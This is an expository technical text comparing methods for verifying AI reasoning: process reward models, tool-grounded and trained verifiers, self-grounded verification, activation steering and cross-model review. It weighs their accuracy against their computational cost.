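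Comparisons that ignore the computation verifiers use make verification look better than it is. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a generative verifier that gave 32 verdicts on each solution to a set of competition problems. It matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but needed eight times as much computation. It eventually beat the best voting result by 3.8%, but with 128 times the computation. The verdicts account for the extra computation. By the formula in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), N solutions with M written verdicts each require N(1 + M) long texts, so one solution with 32 verdicts takes about as much computation as 33 solutions without verdicts.

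A step-by-step check can use many tokens even when it gives a single verdict. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran Theoria, the system that rewrites a solution as a series of justified changes, with small open models and no tools. On 100 science questions, each attempted three times, it approved 35% of the attempts, and 87.6% of the approved answers were right. It generated 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight solutions.

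Voting among eight solutions did nearly as well as Theoria. When the system answered only if enough solutions agreed, it also answered 35% of the questions and got 82.9% of those right, 4.8 points below Theoria. The 95% interval for that difference is −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better. Voting among 30 solutions, which used 1.57 times Theoria's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

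Theoria uses some of its computation on solutions that it never checks. In a separate test run, 52 of the 88 problems that finished without a software error ended before any judge saw the solution, because the system couldn't rewrite it in a valid form. An estimate of the tokens used by tool calls should likewise include failed queries and repairs, which produce no evidence.

Compute can also be spent on longer reasoning. *Think Again or Think Longer?* describes a controller that decides whether a small Qwen model should check and possibly revise its first answer, again without outside tools. The table compares the options on 500 competition problems. The last column gives the share of problems on which a check turned a right answer into a wrong one.

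| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| Check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| First answer, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |

Selective checking used less compute than checking everything and changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. But giving the solver a higher token limit for its first attempt worked about as well and used 28% fewer tokens. Many first answers were wrong because the solver had reached the limit, so the check often finished the solution rather than finding an error in it.

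Results on grade-school problems support this reading. Only 38 of 1,319 first answers hit the limit, and checking those raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Checking all the completed answers lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. *Think Again or Think Longer?* therefore recommends setting a suitable limit for the first answer before adding a controller.

On a set of common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. Voting over five solutions instead raised accuracy to 78.4%, at about five times the cost of one answer. So the best use of the budget depends on the task as well as the price.

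None of these comparisons gave the verifier new evidence, which a tool can provide. In the coin problem, suppose the solver misreads "at most two heads" as "at least two heads" in 60% of its attempts and otherwise answers correctly. A majority vote over 64 solutions will then pick the wrong answer more than 90% of the time, and adding more solutions makes this more likely. A single call to a program that starts from a correct reading of the problem can expose the mistake.

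Voting also doesn't check whether the steps are sound, which matters if a developer wants to train a solver on them or show them to a reader. Step verification makes more sense in those cases, if its verdicts are reliable. When Gupta and colleagues had another language model audit the 105 solutions that Theoria had approved, it rejected 25 whose final answers were right.

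## Gathering the evidence once, or only during training

All the solutions in a best-of-N batch answer the same question about the same image, so a verifier that calls a tool at every step reads the same figure many times. It can instead extract the facts once and reuse them. Another option is to use tools only while training the verifier, which then scores new solutions without them.

### One extraction per problem

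In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a four-stage method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV). They are a different group from the makers of VisualPRM, and they start from a case where VisualPRM gave a high score to a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that isn't in the figure.

1. Extract: a vision model with 7 billion parameters gets the image and the question, but not the solution. It lists the numbers in the figure, the relations between objects and the way the parts fit together, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each fact.
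2. Declare: the solver writes next to each step the visual fact that the step depends on, such as "the radius is 2", or marks the step as not visual.
3. Match: software looks up each declared claim in the list. A claim that matches a number in the list gets that fact's confidence as its score, and a clear claim with no match gets 0. A claim too vague to classify gets 0.5.
4. Discount: software combines the claims' scores into one reliability score for the solution and uses it to shrink the scores of the visual steps.

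The reliability score r is a geometric mean of the M claim scores p₁ to p_M, with a tiny constant ε (0.000001) to keep it above zero:

r = [(p₁ + ε)(p₂ + ε) … (p_M + ε)]^(1/M)

The verifier's own score for a step, R_base, runs from −1 to 1. If the step depends on the image, its final score is

R = σ(10(r − 0.5)) · R_base

where σ is the same squeezing function as in a scalar PRM. If a solution makes four claims and the list supports each with a confidence of 0.95, its visual steps keep 99% of their scores. If one of the four has no match, r drops to 0.03 and they keep about 1%. This applies to all the visual steps, including those whose own claims matched. In a solution with 20 claims, one unsupported claim has much less effect, and the visual steps keep 44%.

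The discount shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a solver misreads the figure and the verifier correctly scores that step −0.9. After a 99% discount, the score is close to a neutral 0, so the solution ranks higher than it would have without EVPV. The matching is also loose. A number counts as supported if it is within 15% of the listed value, so a solver that reads 7 as 8 passes the check.

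### What the extracted facts add

The table shows macro F1 on VisualProcessBench for six general models acting as judges, alone and with EVPV.

| Judge | Alone | With EVPV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 53.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Vision | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 68.6 |

The discount can't have caused these gains. A step counts as correct if its score is above zero, and the discount multiplies the score by a positive number, which never changes its sign. With EVPV switched on, the judge also received the list of facts, so the gains must come from that list.

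Wang and colleagues also trained their own verifier, EVPV-PRM, which scored 67.5. They report 61.7 for TIM-PRM and 62.0 for VisualPRM. Without the list, EVPV-PRM scored 62.1, so the list accounts for most of its lead over the other two. With a plain caption instead of structured facts, it scored 63.4.

In best-of-8 selection the discount can matter, because the size of each step's score affects the ranking. Averaged over six benchmarks, EVPV-PRM reached 46.4% with an 8-billion-parameter solver and 58.3% with a 38-billion-parameter one, compared with 45.1% and 54.1% for VisualPRM. But the discount probably adds little here too, because ranking solutions by the share of steps judged correct, which the discount can't affect, lowered EVPV-PRM's overall results by only 0.7 to 1.0 points.

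In the earlier formula, EVPV sets the share of steps with a tool call to zero and adds one extraction per problem. For 64 ten-step solutions, that extraction replaces roughly 138 TIM-PRM calls, but for a single solution it saves only about one call. Wang and colleagues compare numbers of calls, not measured times. The solver also has to write its declarations, and a judge that uses the extracted list has to read it at every step.

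### When the list is wrong or incomplete

Human annotators checked the extractor's lists for 534 problems. About 18% of the listed facts were wrong (1.3 per problem), and the lists missed 8.5% of the facts needed for a solution (0.6 per problem). Relations, such as which lines are perpendicular, were wrong most often, at 26%.

A wrong fact in the list affects every solution to the problem. If the list gives a radius of 5 when the figure shows 2, solutions that read the figure correctly lose their reliability, while one that misread the radius as 5 does not.

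If the extractor omits a fact, a true claim about it scores 0, the same as an invented one. If a solution needs four facts and the extractor misses each with a probability of 8.5%, it will miss at least one about 30% of the time. The visual steps of every solution that relies on the missing fact are then discounted almost to zero, even when they describe the figure correctly.

Wang and colleagues tested damaged lists. Macro F1 fell steadily as they altered a larger share of the entries. Shuffling the facts lowered it to 59.8, compared with 62.1 without any list. Dropping facts from the list lowered it to 35.8, which is below the score from accepting every step. An incomplete list seems to be far worse than none. The verifier may reject steps whose facts it can't find, although some of the drop could come from unreadable verdicts, which the software counts as "incorrect".

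The solver can also fail to mark a step as dependent on the image, and the discount is then not applied to that step. In a check of 1,780 steps, the 8-billion-parameter solver failed to mark 10.6% of its visual steps, and the 38-billion-parameter solver failed to mark 1.2%.

A tool call made at a given step can look up exactly the fact that step uses, whereas an extractor has to predict that fact from the question alone. A verifier could combine the two by making targeted calls only for claims that have no match in the extractor's list.

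### Training a verifier to look at the image

VisualPRM, which learned from rollout labels, detects wrong calculations much more reliably than misread figures. Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) showed this in *RelPRM* with 100 questions from VisualProcessBench. For each question, they wrote true and false versions of a calculation and of a statement about the figure. VisualPRM scored the true version higher in 95 of the calculation pairs but only 64 of the figure pairs.

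In one case, the figure shows a triangle with a marked 60° angle. Changing 20 cos 60° = 10 to 20 cos 60° = 11 lowered VisualPRM's score from 0.818 to 0.037. But describing the side next to the marked angle as opposite it raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963.

Gui and colleagues think rollout labels are partly responsible, so they generated the training data with a program. It creates a scene, such as points joined by arrows, draws it, and writes correct and faulty solutions to a question about it. The program has the position of every object in the scene, so it can compute whether each step is true. The training set has 108,000 images and about 1.7 million step labels.

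Training on these labels also uses two techniques to make the score depend on the right part of the image.

The first hides everything in the image that the step doesn't depend on. The model scores the step once with the full image and once with this simpler view. If the model reaches the right verdict more confidently with the simpler view, training moves the full-image score towards that verdict.

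The other technique keeps the text fixed and changes the image. Suppose a step says that circle E is to the left of square R, and the program moves R so that this becomes false. The model's raw scores for the step are z₊ with the image that makes it true and z₋ with the one that makes it false. The penalty is

max(0, 1 − (z₊ − z₋))

which disappears once the true version leads by at least 1. A verifier that judges by the text alone gives both images the same score and gets a penalty of 1. If an edit doesn't affect the evidence for a step, training instead penalizes any change in the score. This comes close to training against confirmation bias directly, because the wording stays the same while the truth of the claim changes.

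The trained verifier, RelPRM, scores each step in a single pass from the original image, without the program or the simpler views. It ranked 82 of the 100 pairs of statements about figures correctly, up from 64, and 97 of the calculation pairs. Ranking a pair doesn't involve a threshold, so RelPRM has become better at telling true statements from false ones, not just stricter.

The next table shows how much each part of the training contributes. Gui and colleagues built the RelProcessBench test with the same program. Guessing scores 50 on it.

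| Version | VisualProcessBench | RelProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM, the starting point | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Checked labels only | 63.2 | 65.1 |
| Labels and edited images | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| Labels and simpler views | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| RelPRM, with all three | 66.2 | 68.4 |

On the program's own kind of problem, the labels bring most of the gain. On VisualProcessBench, they bring only 1.2 of the 4.2 points, and even that figure is uncertain. Gui and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.8 and *Grounding the Score* used 0.5, yet both papers report identical scores for VisualPRM on every part of the benchmark, probably taken from an earlier publication. The 3-point gain over the labels-only version is a more reliable comparison. Because the cutoffs differ, RelPRM's 66.2 and EVPV-PRM's 67.5 don't show which is better.

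RelPRM scored 70.9 on new scenes described in familiar wording, but 64.2 when the wording was also new. Part of what it learned is apparently tied to the program's phrasing, which varies much less than real solvers' writing.

### Labels from formal verification

For logic and mathematics, formal verification tools can provide exact labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FoVer, which uses two such tools, Z3 and Isabelle. A language model writes a solution in formal notation, and the tool checks each step separately.

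Suppose the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and A, and a step derives C from B and "if A then B". The tool searches for a case in which the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. It finds one where B is true and C is false, so it labels the step "incorrect". The step should have used "if B then C" instead of "if A then B". Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps this way, half of them incorrect steps, and trained two small models on them as scalar PRMs.

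These PRMs then judged solutions in ordinary language, without formal translation, so they avoided translation errors. On ProcessBench, the chance that the verifier scores a randomly chosen correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for a Llama model and from 76% to 86% for a Qwen model. This measure doesn't depend on a threshold either. But the baselines were the same models before any training as verifiers, so some of the gain may come from practice at judging steps rather than from the quality of the labels.

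The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. In best-of-7 selection on four sets of mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM. On three unrelated tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects, the Llama PRM gained 6 points and the Qwen PRM only 1. Both did better there on average than PRMs trained on human or rollout labels for mathematics.

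Formal training can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step harmlessly rounds 5.444… to 5.44. The Llama model gave this step a score of 1.00 before training and 0.68 afterwards.

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain the transfer with a mathematical bound. In simplified form, it states that

error on new tasks ≤ training error + label error + (1 + 2L)D + terms that shrink with more data

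L measures how abruptly the verifier's score can change between similar steps. D is the distance between the formal tasks and the new ones. It ranges from 0, if they contain the same steps equally often, to 1, if they have no steps in common. More data doesn't reduce the label error or D.

The bound is of little use for FoVer, however, because formal proofs and English solutions have almost no steps in common. D is therefore close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. It also doesn't account for differences in what counts as correct, such as the one in the rounding example. The evidence that formal labels help with ordinary reasoning therefore comes from experiments.

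*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests models that judge formal proofs. It found that general ability as a judge carried over to this task better than specialized training in theorem proving. Developers can also skip the verifier and train the solver on checked steps. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), software extracts the claims in a solver's reasoning, checks them against rules or a specialized program, and uses the results as a reward.

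### How much a trained scorer can replace a tool

Some scientific tools are too slow to call at every step. Comparing a protein with those in a public database, for example, can take several minutes. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore used tools to prepare training data for a verifier that works without the tools.

To create the data, strong language models solved science problems with code and web search, and the software ran every call. If the code crashed or the search found nothing, the step was labeled "incorrect". Otherwise the label depended on rollouts from that step and on a language model's judgment of whether the solver had chosen the tool well and used its output properly. So running a call gives a reliable label only when the call fails outright.

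Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a tool's benefit remains in the trained verifier. They used steps with tool calls from problems about molecules and proteins.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 51% | 0.7 seconds |
| Sci-PRM | 76% | 0.8 seconds |
| Untrained model with live tools | 86% | 283 seconds |

Training closed about 70% of the gap at almost no cost in time. Sci-PRM still got 24% of the steps wrong, compared with 14% for the model with live tools. (One passage of the paper gives the latter's accuracy as 81%, which would make the difference smaller.)

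Across all subjects, Sci-PRM's F1 score was 0.56 on steps with tool calls and 0.83 on other steps. The untrained model scored 0.50 and 0.77, so training improved both scores but didn't reduce the gap between them.

In a test of distinguishing real scientific papers from invented ones, Sci-PRM rejected 88% of the invented papers but accepted only 54% of the real ones. Its sensitivity (d′) works out to 1.28, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model, so training somewhat improved its ability to recognize fake citations. But it can't check whether a paper that appeared last month exists, as a search engine can.

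How much training can help a verifier therefore depends on whether its input contains the evidence. RelPRM receives the image, which contains most of the evidence it needs, so it can improve by learning where to look. The result of a protein search isn't in the problem or the image, so without the tool a verifier can only guess it from similar cases in its training data.

### One problem under each method

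Suppose a figure shows a right triangle with a longest side of 20 and a marked angle of 60°. The side next to that angle, y, is also the base of a rectangle with a height of 3, and the question asks for the rectangle's area. Since y is 20 cos 60° = 10, the area is 30. A solver writes eight solutions of four steps each. Five are correct, and the other three each contain one mistake:

- one takes y to be the side opposite the marked angle;
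- one reads the height as 8;
- one calculates 20 cos 60° as 11.

In this example, any verifier catches the wrong calculation, but the height is printed too small for it to read, so it accepts whatever number the solution gives. A separate vision model can read the height. The trained scorer has learned to check which side is next to an angle, while the untrained verifier accepts whichever side the solution names.

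| Method | Tool calls | Mistakes missed | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained verifier, no tools | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool call at every step | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| One extraction, complete and correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One extraction, height missing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One extraction, y listed as opposite the angle | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Trained scorer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With a complete list, one extraction does as well as 32 calls. If the list omits the height, the result depends on how the verifier treats unlisted facts. The table shows results for a verifier that ignores the gap. A verifier that rejects every unlisted fact would catch the wrong height but also reject all five correct solutions.

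The extraction that places y opposite the angle does the most damage, but calling the vision model separately at every step might not prevent it. If the model misreads the triangle once, it will probably misread it the same way each time. Separate calls help more with omissions than with repeated misreadings.

At TIM-PRM's rate, a verifier would make about seven calls instead of 32, and each mistake would have only about a one in five chance of being checked with a call. The trained scorer makes no calls, but it cannot determine the height through further analysis. Asking the vision model once would provide the height, and the same answer could be used for all eight solutions.

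## Reducing the bias without outside evidence

A developer without a suitable tool or a program that generates checked training examples can still change what the verifier reads, which model does the verifying, or how strict it is. Some of these changes make the verifier less influenced by the solver's text or make its errors differ from the solver's, while others only shift its threshold for accepting a step.

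### Describing success before judging

Andrade and colleagues developed Self-Grounded Verification (SGV) as a remedy for the agreement bias they had found in models that judge agents. It needs no training. Suppose an agent has to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The verifying model first gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people typically accomplish such tasks. It then gets the full record of what the agent did and judges it with this description in view. In simplified notation, the model samples from two distributions:

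k ~ P(k | q, C, τ₀)

v ~ P(v | q, C, τ, k)

Here q is the task, C the instructions, τ₀ the opening screenshot, τ the full record, k the description and v the verdict. The agent's actions appear only in the second distribution, so they can't affect the description.

The table shows how SGV changed the results of five verifiers on the web and desktop tasks combined, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

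| Verifier | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% → 90% | 66% → 49% | 1.34 → 1.31 | −1.08 → −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% → 92% | 60% → 35% | 1.50 → 1.79 | −1.00 → −0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 88% | 45% → 24% | 1.68 → 1.88 | −0.71 → −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% → 87% | 36% → 22% | 1.64 → 1.90 | −0.46 → −0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 86% → 85% | 22% → 13% | 1.85 → 2.16 | −0.15 → +0.05 |

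GPT-4.1 mini improved the most, gaining 25 points in failure detection and 14 in accuracy. All five verifiers became stricter, and all except Flash-Lite also became better at telling failures from successes.

SGV does more than move the threshold, as a comparison with the fitted cutoff confirms. The cutoff made Gemini 2.5 Flash stricter but hardly more sensitive. On the same third of the web tasks, SGV detected 71% of failures and accepted 84% of successes, compared with 68% and 77% for the cutoff. SGV also needed no labelled examples and only one verdict per task, while the cutoff needed eight.

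The gain depends on writing the description first. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote it with the agent's behaviour already in view, it caught 49% of the failures on the web tasks, compared with 47% without a description. Moving the description to a separate earlier step, with almost the same prompts, raised this to 67%, and a dedicated prompt raised it to 71%. This is good evidence that SGV reduces the influence of the material under review.

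The share of successes accepted fell most for GPT-4.1 mini on the web tasks, from 94% to 84%. Some of these rejections are defensible, because the scripts accept certain shortcuts. When the verifier supervised an agent, wrong rejections affected 7.4% of the web tasks, but the agent usually did some extra checking and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of tasks went from success to failure. Supervision with SGV raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 54%, while the ordinary verifier raised it to 46%. Supervision with SGV used 2.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, compared with 1.5 times for the ordinary verifier.

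Andrade and colleagues also compared SGV with giving the verifier a web search tool. Search didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash detect failures. With the model's thinking mode on, search raised failure detection from 55% to 61% but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 90% to 73%, so d′ fell from 1.41 to 0.89. Using search only to write the SGV description lowered failure detection from 71% to 65%.

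This comparison is weak evidence about tools in general. The screenshots show whether the agent compared prices, and a web search can't add to that. The model also already had information about how people shop online, so it had little to look up. A fairer comparison would have used a tool that inspected the shop's database.

SGV helps much less when the model misreads the evidence. In one failure, the agent miscounted the objects in an image and the verifier made the same mistake, so a good description of the task did not help. Combining descriptions from three model families raised failure detection from 71% to 76%, perhaps because each family's descriptions included requirements the others had missed, but the same model still read the screenshots.

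Andrade and colleagues tested SGV on agents, not on written reasoning. To check written reasoning with SGV, the model would have to describe what a solution must establish. This is because working out only the answer can lead the model to endorse flawed steps, as *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports.

### Steering the verifier's strictness

Zhou and colleagues looked inside the verifier for the bias toward accepting solutions. They noticed that Qwen3-8B's written analyses often seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. In one case, a solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The verifier repeated the solution's steps without recalculating them and accepted the result.

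Generative verifiers usually write one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's internal state at the blank line already leans toward accepting or rejecting the next step. To test this, they built a steering vector, a set of numbers they add to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction.

They started with 500 flawed solutions and had the verifier analyze each one 16 times. They kept the solutions for which it accepted everything at least once and found the right error at least once. For each analysis, they recorded the activations at the blank line just before the paragraph about the faulty step. The vector is the difference between two averages:

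d_strict = mean(true rejections) − mean(false acceptances)

Another 500 solutions, all correct, gave a vector for leniency in the same way, from true acceptances and false rejections. During verification, the software replaces the activations h at each blank line with

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

where α sets the strength of the push and ‖h‖ is the length of h, which stays the same.

On competition problems, the strict vector reduced false acceptances by up to a third, and the lenient one reduced false rejections by up to 56.5%. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of the model's 36 layers. With the strict vector, the verifier calculated that the expression in the example equals x + 59 and rejected the step.

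These results show that the state before a paragraph influences the verdict in it, but not that it determines the verdict. The verifier had reached both verdicts on the same solutions in different attempts. The steered analysis also contained a real calculation, so the vector may prompt the model to check the step instead of reversing a decision.

Steering every analysis in the same direction mostly shifts the verifier's threshold for accepting a solution. The strict vector catches more errors but rejects more correct solutions, and the lenient vector does the opposite. Zhou and colleagues therefore developed a selective version, VerifySteer. A small trained network, the probe, estimates whether the solution is correct from the verifier's activations for the problem and solution. VerifySteer then applies the strict vector to solutions that are probably wrong, the lenient one to those that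 are probably right, and neither in uncertain cases. It also leaves the activations unchanged at blank lines where they already point in the chosen direction.

The next table compares VerifySteer with a majority vote over several analyses. The scores are F1 as ProcessBench defines it, and the last column gives the vote's compute relative to VerifySteer's.

| Verifier and benchmark | One analysis | Majority vote | VerifySteer | Compute of the vote |
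|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 (4 votes) | 29.7 | 3.7× |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 (4 votes) | 72.3 | 4.0× |
| Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 (8 votes) | 33.4 | 7.0× |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 (8 votes) | 51.1 | 6.3× |

The results for FARE-20B, a model already trained as a verifier, are the clearest evidence that selective steering does more than make a verifier stricter. Steering raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 37.3% on flawed solutions and from 76.2% to 81.0% on correct ones. Voting over repeated samples raised accuracy on correct solutions to 87.3% but left it at 28.3% on flawed ones. It removed occasional false alarms but did not catch errors that the verifier usually missed.

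The additional sensitivity probably comes from the probe, which is itself a trained verifier. It was trained on solutions labelled by a group of PRMs, so VerifySteer uses other models' judgments during preparation, even though the verifier's weights don't change. The probe may also detect signs of an error in the verifier's internal state that don't affect its verdict, much as the probe for GPT-oss-20B flagged shuffled solutions that the model had accepted.

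Steering does little about shared errors. The vector comes only from solutions whose error the verifier caught at least once in 16 attempts. If the verifier shares the solver's error and accepts the step every time, that solution contributes nothing to the vector. Even the steered FARE-20B failed on more than 60% of the flawed solutions to the hard problems in Hard2Verify, which is consistent with this limit. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which developers using a closed model don't have.

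### New sessions, other models and restricted inputs

A simpler way to limit what the verifier reads is to start a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) reported that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews only the finished text, without the conversation that produced it. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), weakened this result. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. After Song excluded one run of uncertain origin, the F1 score was 28.6 in a new session and 27.1 in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance.

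Using a different model as the reviewer had a clearer effect, but only when its review was combined with Claude's. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. This suggests that the models miss partly different errors, though GPT-5.4 may also be the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces that allow the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that again could be chance. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude's own review in a new session. The automatic scoring is also rough, because it counts any comment on the right line, even one that doesn't identify the error.

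In tests by Lu and colleagues, the advantage of using a verifier from another model family was clearest for the strongest models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. When these models checked their own answers, the answers they accepted were right hardly more often than the solver's answers overall. A new session with the same model removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but only a different model can supply knowledge that the solver lacks.

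*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-writing system that attempts open research problems in mathematics. In early versions, the same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and the checker often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to shared reasoning tendencies, though they give no error rates.

They then divided the checking into stages. One verifier first compares the claim the proof establishes with the original problem word by word, looks up every cited theorem in its source and tests the overall structure. Another verifier examines each step only if the proof passes these checks. With GPT-5.5, this version accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts later accepted all 17.

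In that set of 214, GPT-5.5 also wrote the proofs, so the improvement didn't require a different model. It may come from the staged checks, from a stronger model than in the early attempts, or from looking up citations, which brings in outside evidence. Seventeen accepted proofs is also a small sample. If they were independent, a true error rate of 16% would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. An and colleagues don't report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

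*Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) restricts the verifier's input further. Its system for theoretical physics keeps a ledger in which every entry lists the earlier entries it depends on. When the verifier reviews a step, it receives only that step's entry and its declared dependencies. It restates the claim in its own terms, judges whether the dependencies support it and tries to derive it by another route, using its own software tools if necessary.

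Such a verifier checks each earlier step without access to the final answer, so a correct answer can't bias the check. It should also catch gaps, such as the missing subtraction in Henry's bike trip. As with Theoria, every later step could still be valid if the problem was misread, so Solver Agent has a second verifier that checks the whole ledger against the original problem.

The solver selects which steps go to the first verifier, so an error in a step it doesn't flag may go unchecked until the final review. Morgensztern and colleagues found the system more reliable than ordinary chat interfaces, but they report no acceptance rates and warn that the reviewers can miss errors too.

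### Proposing an error and validating it

Judging a step in isolation can also cause false alarms, as it did with the equation checker. OSVerify, the method in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), therefore keeps the whole solution in view. A proposer looks for possible errors and a validator examines each one, since checking a specific objection should be easier than finding it.

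The software splits the solution in half and then splits each half again. The proposer examines the whole and every part, and explains how each suspected error could invalidate the solution. For each suspicion, the validator decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial, and repeats this 16 times. The score for rejecting solution y to problem x is

s(x, y) = max over e of P(substantial | x, y, e)

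where e is a proposed error and P is estimated from the share of the validator's verdicts. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold. One serious error is enough, however many proposals the validator dismisses.

Nie and colleagues compared this with a vote over 16 ordinary verdicts, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected under this limit. FirstProof-Eval contains research-level problems, and Putnam100 contains problems from a university competition.

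| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over whole solutions | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting did, and training the validator raised the reduction to 57%. Both methods had the same limit on false rejections, so the gain reflects better sensitivity rather than a stricter threshold. More computation alone doesn't explain it either, because on FirstProof-Eval OSVerify did better at every token budget, and voting stopped improving as votes were added.

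The size of the gain is less certain. Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test, which inflates the results of every method with an adjustable threshold. On Putnam100, where training helped most, the valid solutions are official ones and the invalid ones come from language models, so a verifier could partly tell them apart by style. FirstProof-Eval is a better test of the trained validator because its problems were not used in training, and there training added only 4.3 points.

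OSVerify probably weakens the influence of the text, because the proposer has to look for faults and the validator has a specific objection to consider. But if the same model fills both roles, it can make the same mistake in both. A model that treats cos θ as equal to cos(180° − θ) may never propose that step as an error, and if another model did, the validator might dismiss the objection. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly every error the proposer found, so the number of errors caught was limited by those the proposer missed.

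With stronger models, the search can find errors that earlier reviews overlooked. Nie and colleagues applied OSVerify to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results still held after corrections. In a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, OSVerify found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. The evidence for these mistakes was in the papers, so a better search was enough to find them.

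### When the missing fact is in neither the model nor the text

*VeriHarness* (2026) lists four reasons why a model can improve on its own output by verifying it. First, disagreements between several attempts can show the verifier where to look. Second, a narrower task lets it focus on one claim. Third, it can look up a source or repeat a calculation. Fourth, it can follow checking procedures that people wrote or that the system learned from past failures. The first two need no outside evidence, but they help only if the model can recognize the right answer once it looks in the right place.

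Suppose that 100 steps each depend on a date that the verifier doesn't know and the text doesn't establish, and that half of the dates are right. With no clue to which dates are right, the verifier accepts right and wrong steps at the same rate, so d′ is zero. If it accepts 80% of the steps, it accepts 40 right ones and 40 wrong ones. If steering lowers that to 20%, it accepts 10 of each. It accepts fewer wrong steps, which may help in training, but half of the steps it accepts are still wrong.

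Neither writing down the requirements first nor dividing the work between a proposer and a validator supplies the date. MirageCheck has the same limit, because the same model answers its specific questions. A different model may be able to supply the date, in which case it acts as an outside source.

These methods can still show that a step lacks support. If the solver has to state what each step depends on, a date without a source is easy to spot, and a verifier that may answer "unsupported" doesn't have to guess. Disagreement between several solutions can also show that the solver's date is uncertain, though agreement doesn't show that it is right. A developer could use either signal to decide which step to look up, including some that the verifier would have accepted with confidence.
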